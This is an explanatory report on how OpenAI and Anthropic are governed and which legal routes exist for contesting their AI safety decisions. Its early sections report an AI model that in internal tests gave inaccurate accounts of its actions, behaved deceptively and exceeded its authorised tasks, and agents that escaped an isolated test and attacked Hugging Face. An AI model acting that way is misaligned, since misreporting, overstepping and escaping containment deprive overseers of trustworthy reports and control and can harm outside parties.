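# Governance of AI companies and the channels for challenging their safety decisions

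## Safety decisions, company forms and who may contest them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make most of the decisions about its safety themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, choose when to train a new model, how to test it and whether to sell it. A bad choice can harm people who have never used the product. Shareholders, state prosecutors and employees have some legal means of contesting these choices, and outside critics have a few. Their chances of success depend on the company's legal form and on who makes the decisions within it.

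A safety decision is a company's choice to train, test, contain, release, restrict, pause or withhold an AI system in view of the harm it could do. Many of these decisions come before release, the stage that attracts the most attention. OpenAI's *path to astra*, an account of how the company prepared its Astra series of models, describes a two-week pause in some training after a security incident in July 2026. The company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen safety. Employees of both companies described debates about keeping future models inside the laboratory or halting the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic held that keeping a model in-house does not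 remove the risk.

### Too careful or too careless

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help, and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify. The Free Press Journal, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, called the move a rare case of a major developer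 shelving a model on safety grounds.

Jain explained that the model “didn't quite meet the bar”. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The persistence that helped make the model worth selling also made it risky, so caution meant giving up some commercial value.

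Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly how much shelving the model cost the company. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited nearly two months for an upgrade. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until the next year, but did not link the delay to the shelved model. OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it later cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in making this argument because it was asking its rivals to accept the same limits, but an investor could still cite the admission against the company.

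Pressure on safety decisions is likely to grow as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud judgment about decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

The second decision went wrong in the opposite way. In July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment it had tried to isolate. The agents escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety decision was how to contain and monitor the test, since no one at OpenAI chose the attack. One of the two models involved was not publicly available. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November,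 alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor such testing. According to the CBS News article *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

A shareholder might challenge a safety decision by arguing that the company was too careful and cost investors money, while anyone might object that it was so careless that outsiders were harmed or could have been.

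Shareholders who think a company too careful can point to the law on directors' duties to the company and its investors. Company law gives outsiders who think it too careless no similar basis for a complaint, so they depend mostly on prosecutors or on showing that the company injured them personally. However, the company responsible for an attack like the one on Hugging Face can also lose money through lawsuits and lost customers, and its shareholders can then complain of carelessness themselves. A person who cares mainly about public safety may therefore find that a shareholder is the best available plaintiff.

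### The people and documents inside a company

A corporation's shareholders usually elect its directors. The directors, acting as a board, have the final say over the business and appoint the executives who run it day to day. A board may vote on a major model release or leave the decision to executives. Someone contesting a decision needs to know which happened, because a court will look at what the directors knew and did. A public statement from a head of safety does not establish what the directors knew or did.

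Two documents set a company's internal rules. The charter, which the company files with the state where it incorporates, covers matters such as its purpose, its classes of shares and each class's votes. The bylaws cover procedures, such as how shareholders call a meeting or nominate a director. If the two conflict, the charter prevails. A company can use either document to restrict lawsuits, but changing the charter normally takes a shareholder vote, whereas a board can often change the bylaws alone. The law of the state of incorporation governs relations between directors and shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. Delaware law therefore governs the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, although both companies work from San Francisco.

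OpenAI also publishes a statement of principles called its Charter, which is easy to confuse with the legal document. In it, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty so broad can bind anyone.

A fiduciary duty, in its ordinary legal sense, is narrower and much stricter. It obliges a director to act for the company and those it serves with care, which means becoming informed before deciding, and with loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of the director's own. Latsonas illustrates loyalty with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two partners who had leased a property together. When the landlord offered one of them a new and better lease, he took it without telling the other, and the court held that he had breached his duty. The duty worked in that case because the partner owed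 it to an identifiable person.

Most challenges to a board's decision fail because of the business judgment rule, the presumption under which courts leave informed, disinterested board decisions alone. Suppose a shareholder argued that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost the company two months of sales. The judge would first ask whether the directors had the relevant information, whether any of them stood to gain personally, and whether they acted in good faith. Unless the shareholder could show a failure on one of these points, the judge would almost never consider whether the delay was worth the lost sales. The rule protects a bold release in the same way as a cautious delay, as long as the board informed itself properly and the release broke no law.

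Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Fortune in May 2026 that AI companies should set safety policies with documented expert input, named decision-makers and stated reasons, and that courts could learn to check whether they had. He calls this proposal a “social business judgment standard”. Directors do not owe the public such a process today.

To bring a claim to court, a person first needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. A person who fears an AI system but has not been harmed by it will usually lack standing to sue over it. A person the system has harmed may be able to sue for the loss, but this does not give them the right to enforce the directors' duties to the company. Even a claimant with standing can sue too late. In May 2026 a federal jury found that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had waited too long to sue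 over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins.

Shareholders can bring direct or derivative suits, and the difference often decides a case. In a direct suit, a shareholder complains of a personal loss, such as the denial of a vote. In a derivative suit, the shareholder sues in the company's name, usually against its directors, because the company suffered the loss. Delaware courts distinguish the two by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. Lost sales from a shelved model would be the company's loss, so a suit over them would be derivative, and any money recovered from the directors would go to the company.

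Derivative suits have further requirements. The shareholder must generally have owned shares at the time of the decision, and must either ask the board to bring the case or show that asking would be pointless, for example because most of the directors face a serious risk of personal liability. The second requirement exists because a legal claim is one of the company's assets, and the board normally decides what to do with those.

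### Three legal forms

The rules above apply with different force depending on whom the directors serve.

In an ordinary corporation, directors serve the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders, who enforce that duty. A board can still delay a dangerous release. Such a release can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so the board can defend the delay as good for long-term profit, and the business judgment rule makes that defence hard to defeat. The duty becomes a problem when a cautious board wants to give up profit that it does not expect to recover.

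A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, its directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This balancing requirement gives directors a second defence against the complaint that they were too careful, since they can openly say that they gave up profit to protect the public.

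The PBC form offers much less help to someone who thinks the company is too careless. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, so the affected people whose interests the directors must weigh have no claim of their own. Latsonas adds that Delaware courts have not yet defined a proper balance. Greg Curtis, executive director of the nonprofit that holds shares in the clothing company Patagonia, a well-known PBC, told Latsonas in an interview that he worried boards can avoid real scrutiny of their decisions by invoking several competing aims. On this evidence, the PBC form protects directors more than it helps the public challenge them.

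A nonprofit corporation has no owners and may not distribute profits to private individuals. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter. Enforcing that purpose falls largely to state attorneys general, because donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to do so. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware raised the possibility of blocking OpenAI's reorganisation, and the company reached an agreement with them before completing the change in October 2025.

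Latsonas writes that attorneys general also exercise general oversight over PBCs, but they will normally need law other than Delaware's PBC statute to challenge one, because that statute makes share ownership a condition for suing over the balancing requirement. They may be able to use charity law where a nonprofit controls the company, as at OpenAI. Consumer protection and public nuisance law, which California has used against OpenAI, apply regardless of the company's form.

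Gadinis doubts that any of these forms can secure safety by itself. His main evidence is that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but Microsoft and some seven hundred employees got the decision reversed within days. The episode shows that a board with a clear legal right to decide can still lose to the people who supply the money and do the work, though one case cannot show that legal form never matters.

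In late 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI Group, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group. After OpenAI's reorganisation, a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, listed Google DeepMind (part of Google), Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is also for-profit.

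A company's statements about its legal form can be unreliable. xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it still claimed the status in court a year later. For anyone planning a challenge, the current charter on file with the state is a more reliable source.

### The channels

People can contest a safety decision through six channels, which differ most in what they can force a company to do. Suits by shareholders and prosecutors offer the clearest route to a court order that changes a company's conduct. For example, California is seeking injunctions, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from OpenAI, but no court has yet ruled on its allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Where insiders hold most of the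 votes, they can decide a shareholder vote on their own. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the voting power, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

| Channel | Who may use it | What it can compel | What most often closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder suit | Shareholders; in a PBC balancing case, only those above the ownership threshold | A court order, or damages that usually go to the company | The business judgment rule, too small a holding, or a mandatory arbitration clause, which sends claims to private arbitrators |
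| Records demand (a request to inspect company documents) | Shareholders with a proper purpose | Access to board minutes and similar documents | A purpose that the court rejects, or a request that reaches too far |
| Shareholder vote | Shareholders who meet the holding and filing rules | A vote, usually advisory | Exclusion of the proposal, or insiders' control of the votes |
| Case by a public prosecutor | State attorneys general and other authorised officials | Documents, injunctions, penalties and repayment | The official's choice not to sue, or a settlement |
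| Employee disclosure | Employees and, under some laws, contractors | Nothing directly; it can start an investigation, and some laws bar retaliation | A concern that falls outside the protecting law, or fear of losing pay or shares |
| Outside criticism | Anyone | Nothing directly; it can bring pressure from the public, customers and officials | Lack of inside information, or the cost of defending a lawsuit, which an anti-SLAPP law (a law for quickly ending suits aimed at public speech) can reduce |

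## Finding who decides at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models, through special shares called Class N. The two organisations have largely the same directors. When they took their present form in October 2025, the Foundation also held 26% of the Group's equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

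Two state attorneys general oversee the arrangement because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI that means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. She and Bonta, her counterpart in California, pressed the company to change the plan, and it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Bonta's office and OpenAI then signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, on closely matching terms. In the memorandum, "NFP" means the Foundation and "PBC" means the Group.

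### Tracing a release

If OpenAI's managers had decided to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 instead of shelving it, the two boards, a Foundation committee and the attorneys general could each have tried to stop them on different grounds.

Managers can delay or cancel a launch for any lawful reason, and the memorandum does not require them to tell the state beforehand. Their main internal standard is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on when a model is safe enough to release. Under this policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI.

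Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign led by lawyers who opposed OpenAI's conversion, found that the narrower policy omits several promises, including one to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the narrower policy, so anyone who accuses the company of breaking a safety promise should check which policy contains it.

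The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power to stop a launch. It is part of the Foundation's board, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the Group's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee must base its decisions only on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The memorandum sets no notice period for halting a release, so the committee can act at once.

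Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over new models. The memorandum supports a power to block them but leaves open how that power works day to day. The details are in the contract and in a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had published neither by September 2026. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether every launch needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

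It is also unclear how much power the committee has to stop work before release. It oversees both development and deployment, but the only power to halt that the memorandum spells out is for releases. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so this gap could matter more than the power over releases.

The Group's own board could also have voted against the launch. Under the Group's charter, directors deciding safety and security issues must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For these issues, the rule replaces the balancing requirement that normally applies to a PBC. If a shareholder complained that a delay had cost the company sales, directors could respond that the charter forbids them to weigh those sales. The rule could also help someone challenge a launch as too risky. Minutes showing that directors approved the launch because of its expected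 revenue would be strong evidence of a breach, although the challenger would still need standing to sue.

The Foundation could not have achieved the same result just by choosing the Group's directors. In a letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained that a director elected by the nonprofit would still have a duty to balance profit against the mission. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who favoured profit, but the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The charter rule solves this by changing the duty, but it applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those words. If directors treated a launch as an ordinary commercial matter, they could weigh profit again.

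If the Group's board had approved the launch, the Foundation's board could still have acted through the committee or replaced the Group's directors. Only the Foundation can appoint those directors. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, and every share carried one vote, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Issuing new shares could shrink that stake and make removal easier.

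The attorneys general cannot veto a launch and have no right to advance notice of one. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta's office may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those transactions, but the memorandum does not extend this right to testing a model. The office receives information mainly through meetings. Senior staff of the Group must offer to meet every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must offer to meet twice a year.

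To stop a launch, an attorney general would therefore have to go to court. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement, and California can bring disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain suggests another argument, that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission by letting a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in the state's 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, names both the Foundation and the Group but relies on unfair competition and nuisance law.

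The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it. Anyone who believes OpenAI has broken it can send evidence to the attorneys general, who decide whether to act.

### Charter terms and contract terms

The legal strength of each safeguard depends on the document that contains it. Charter terms bind the Group's directors directly, and changing the most important ones requires the Foundation's written approval. Other safeguards exist only in contracts or in the agreements with the two states.

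| Safeguard | Where it sits | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The mission, and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Group's charter | A charter amendment with the Foundation's written approval; a change to the mission also requires 21 days' notice to California |
| The Foundation's sole right to appoint the Group's directors | The Group's charter, through the Class N shares | A charter amendment with the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice, or a decision by the Foundation to give up the shares |
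| The committee's power to halt a release | A 2024 decision of the nonprofit's board, backed by the agreements with both states | A new board decision, with advance notice to California of any material change; abolishing the power would break the agreements |
| The committee's approval right | An unpublished contract between the Foundation and the Group | An amendment by those two parties, who must promptly send California any material change |
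| Foundation-only directors, a majority of independent directors on the Group's board, and yearly public reports | The agreements with the states | For the California memorandum, the consent of both the attorney general and OpenAI |

OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of a change to its mission, but this requirement does not expressly cover repeal of the rule that puts the mission first. Repeal would contradict the memorandum, and Jennings secured a separate promise of advance notice of significant governance changes, so OpenAI could hardly repeal the rule unnoticed. California would still be less certain how long it had to respond.

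The Class N shares are a larger weakness because the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds them, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing.

In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Both states required the Group to adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain considers this requirement an improvement, but argues that the promise does not bind the company because it is not in the Group's legal charter.

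### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to check the Group, but by late 2026 nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the Group's board. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026. In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation announced that he would attend the Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

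A majority of the Foundation's full board is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four shared directors to replace anyone at the Group. One of the shared directors is Sam Altman, the Group's chief executive. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance". That reasoning makes sense for routine business, but less so for a dispute over a dangerous launch, where the Foundation may need to overrule the Group.

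Christiano strengthens the committee more than he changes the vote count. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government on AI standards, and in that job he has agreed to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

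Christiano's appointment also raises a minor question about the word "current". The memorandum called for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed it. Delaware's summary simply requires two Foundation-only directors, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accepts that his arrival met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline.

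The same critics object to directors' outside business interests. They cite a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These interests matter because most of the Group's directors must be independent, and the Group's board itself decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment. They don't prove that any director put money ahead of safety.

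The Foundation has a financial interest too. It will receive extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could tempt the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

### What the 2023 crisis revealed

The nonprofit's board had more formal power over OpenAI's business when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 than the Foundation has today. It still had to take him back after a majority of employees threatened to quit, according to The Markup (2025), and Microsoft offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

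*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation based on "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a buyer offers to take over a responsible company and raise its profits by making it less responsible. Each small shareholder knows that a single vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who would prefer a responsible company sell. Boards that want to avoid a takeover start to prioritize profit themselves.

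The chapter argues that the pressure at AI start-ups comes less from ordinary shareholders than from employees and suppliers who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they gain if the company's value rises, but they can also withhold labour or computing power that the company cannot easily replace. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares, the second in February 2024. Altman's dismissal had put such gains at risk, and outside investors had begun to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's servers.

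The evidence for this account is circumstantial. The chapter presents the account as speculation, and employees might have made the same threat out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of the board. But the incentives the chapter describes have probably grown since. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and gave all owners ordinary shares that rise with the Group's value. The charter's safety rule binds directors, but it doesn't stop employees from leaving or a supplier from applying pressure.

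The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear only years after employees have received their shares.

OpenAI has also made it harder to dismiss Altman. Removing the chief executive used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, but bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia University law professor and an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. If the Group's board consists only of the nine shared directors, eight are not employees, so dismissal would take six votes and three directors could block it. The Foundation could overcome their opposition by replacing Group directors,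 but it would need the votes of people who sit on both boards.

Halting one model threatens employees' wealth much less than removing the chief executive does, so the committee may succeed where the 2023 board failed.

### The committee's record in 2026

The committee has used its power at least twice. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested two delays of models and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. But he did not say publicly which models the committee delayed or how much money was at stake, so it is hard to judge how the committee would fare in a serious conflict.

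Kolter gave this testimony before the attack on Hugging Face, and much less is public about what the committee did afterwards. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired the server and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

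A committee with approval rights over safety could reasonably have expected to hear about the decision to resume. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about that decision or about earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation into the incident.

Published reports also do not establish whether the committee ordered the August pause in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, approved them, or learned of them later, so neither step is evidence that the Foundation's oversight worked. Someone contesting a similar decision should look for committee minutes and for records of what management told the committee and when.

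The committee may also lack the staff to investigate for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the Group. Taylor testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. But under the memorandum, the Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what that means, so a shortage of staff would be partly the Foundation's responsibility.

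### Critics and officials on the outcome

Jennings described the result as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". California Attorney General Bonta likewise said his office had won concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain agreed in November 2025 that the attorneys general had achieved a great deal, and called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. That proposal would have given the nonprofit no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

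The result looks worse compared with the structure OpenAI had from 2019 to 2025. The nonprofit then managed the whole business, the mission outranked profit in every decision, and AGI was to remain under the nonprofit's control. The Foundation now has only its power over the Group's directors and a decisive say on safety and security. This is why the same campaign can praise the concessions and still call the restructuring a major loss for the public.

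By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had checked twenty commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found possible breaches of three: the rule that puts the mission first on safety, the duty to supply the Foundation with resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. On the safety rule, the campaign relied mainly on the Hugging Face attack. The attack is good evidence of poor containment, but proving a breach of the rule would require evidence about what the directors considered.

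The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and the number of shared directors supports this. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams over about two years. Alnoor Ebrahim, in Fortune (2026), takes the new mission wording as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety.

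OpenAI's shorter public mission statement may reveal the company's priorities, but it does not change the charter that directors must follow, which makes the charge about the mission legally weaker. The memorandum required the mission in the nonprofit's charter to stay the same, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it after the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI.

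The Group's first yearly report on its progress towards the mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when the committee had delayed a model, what staff the committee had, and what managers had told it before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum entitles California to a copy of the contract that defines the committee's formal powers, so the state can learn those powers without waiting for such a report.

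## Finding who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, outside trustees choose most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control nearly every other shareholder vote. Because Anthropic has been a for-profit company since it started in 2021, it has no nonprofit parent and no agreement with state attorneys general like the one that binds OpenAI. Someone tracing a safety decision there has to rely mainly on the company's charter and its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares.

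The preliminary prospectus is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day.

### Five classes of shares

In most companies, a share carries both a vote and a claim on the company's value. Anthropic separates the two, so a person can hold a large stake without any say in the company, or control a vote with no financial stake.

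| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share on general matters, adding up to 49.9% of the total | Full | Public investors, founders and other shareholders |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon |
| T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
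| F | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders |
| E | Certain limited matters only | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

Anthropic's suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry no vote in the company's elections. Seven technology companies or their affiliates, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26 billion of these shares alongside the listing, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). If one of these companies sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes.

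Suppliers can still pressure Anthropic in other ways. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would lose the sales and still owe for the cloud computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about suppliers with this kind of influence over an AI company, and taking away their votes does little to reduce it.

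### How the trust chooses directors

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. They select directors and advise the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. Anthropic described these roles when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as a trustee.

Accounts differ on how many directors the trust elects, partly because the number rose over time. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a gradually increasing number, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* tied the increases to time and to the money the company had raised. The final prospectus, as summarised in Libnanews' *Anthropic*, settles the question by giving the trust's directors a majority of the board's authorised seats. The preliminary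 prospectus contains the same rule. Because the rule sets a proportion, the trust would elect at least four directors on a board with seven authorised seats.

An authorised seat counts even when it is empty, so the trust could have the right to elect a majority of the board while its appointees were temporarily a minority of the sitting directors. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of sitting directors when the trust added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

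Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in 2026 whether the trust really elects most of the board and answered "Kinda". The blogger thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. If the trust has a majority of only one, a special condition on one seat could decide a divided vote, so it would help a challenger to read the charter's rules for each seat.

The trustees also choose their own successors, according to Parallax's blog post *The Trust*. Anthropic's board picked the first group in 2023, but neither shareholders nor the public have an ordinary vote on who becomes a trustee. The design calls for five trustees, and Parallax lists three: Cuéllar, who now heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security. With so few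 trustees, one appointment or departure can change the outcome of a vote.

Members of the public would struggle to take the trustees to court. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Anthropic created a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated goal and has no such beneficiaries. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article explained, the 2023 terms gave the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. A person who believes the trustees have ignored a danger can write to them but has no evident right to make them act.

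### Tracing a release at Anthropic

If Anthropic's managers planned to release a model that some of their staff considered unsafe, the board could stop them. Its directors would apply the balancing requirement, and the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The balancing requirement lets directors weigh shareholders' financial interests, which OpenAI Group's rule for safety issues does not. So minutes showing that Anthropic's directors approved a launch partly for its revenue would not be damaging on their own. A challenger would have to show that the directors gave no real weight to the danger. In a listed company, shareholders generally need $2 million of stock to bring that claim.

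The trust could not cancel the launch directly. It does not run the company day to day or set strategy, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It could remove its directors and appoint others who might vote against the launch or replace Amodei. As at OpenAI, however, the new directors would have the same duties as their predecessors, so the trustees could not simply give them instructions.

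The trust might also learn of a launch too late to replace directors. Its 2023 terms gave it advance notice of certain key board actions, but the release of one more model would not clearly count as one. If the trustees had only a few days' notice and could not replace directors in time, their advice to the board would matter more than their formal power, although directors would have a reason to listen if they knew the trust could remove them later.

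Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump, but does not describe its powers. Under Delaware law, a board can give a committee most of its own authority or ask it only for advice, so a challenger can't tell from the name whether the committee can halt a release. The committee's written charter should specify this, and listed companies usually publish such charters. A challenger should check whether the charter requires managers to bring every major release to the committee, and whether it lets the committee refuse a release and hire its own experts.

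Even a strong committee at Anthropic would have less legal protection than OpenAI's. California and Delaware both require OpenAI to honor its committee's power to stop a release, but a board that sets up a committee on its own can normally change the committee's powers without outside approval.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating and governance committee to be fully independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. An executive therefore helps oversee the company's governance, even though the trust elects most of the board that supervises her.

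### Working the vote

The founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. If every Class A share voted for a safety proposal and the founders' share voted against it, the proposal would get 49.9% and fail.

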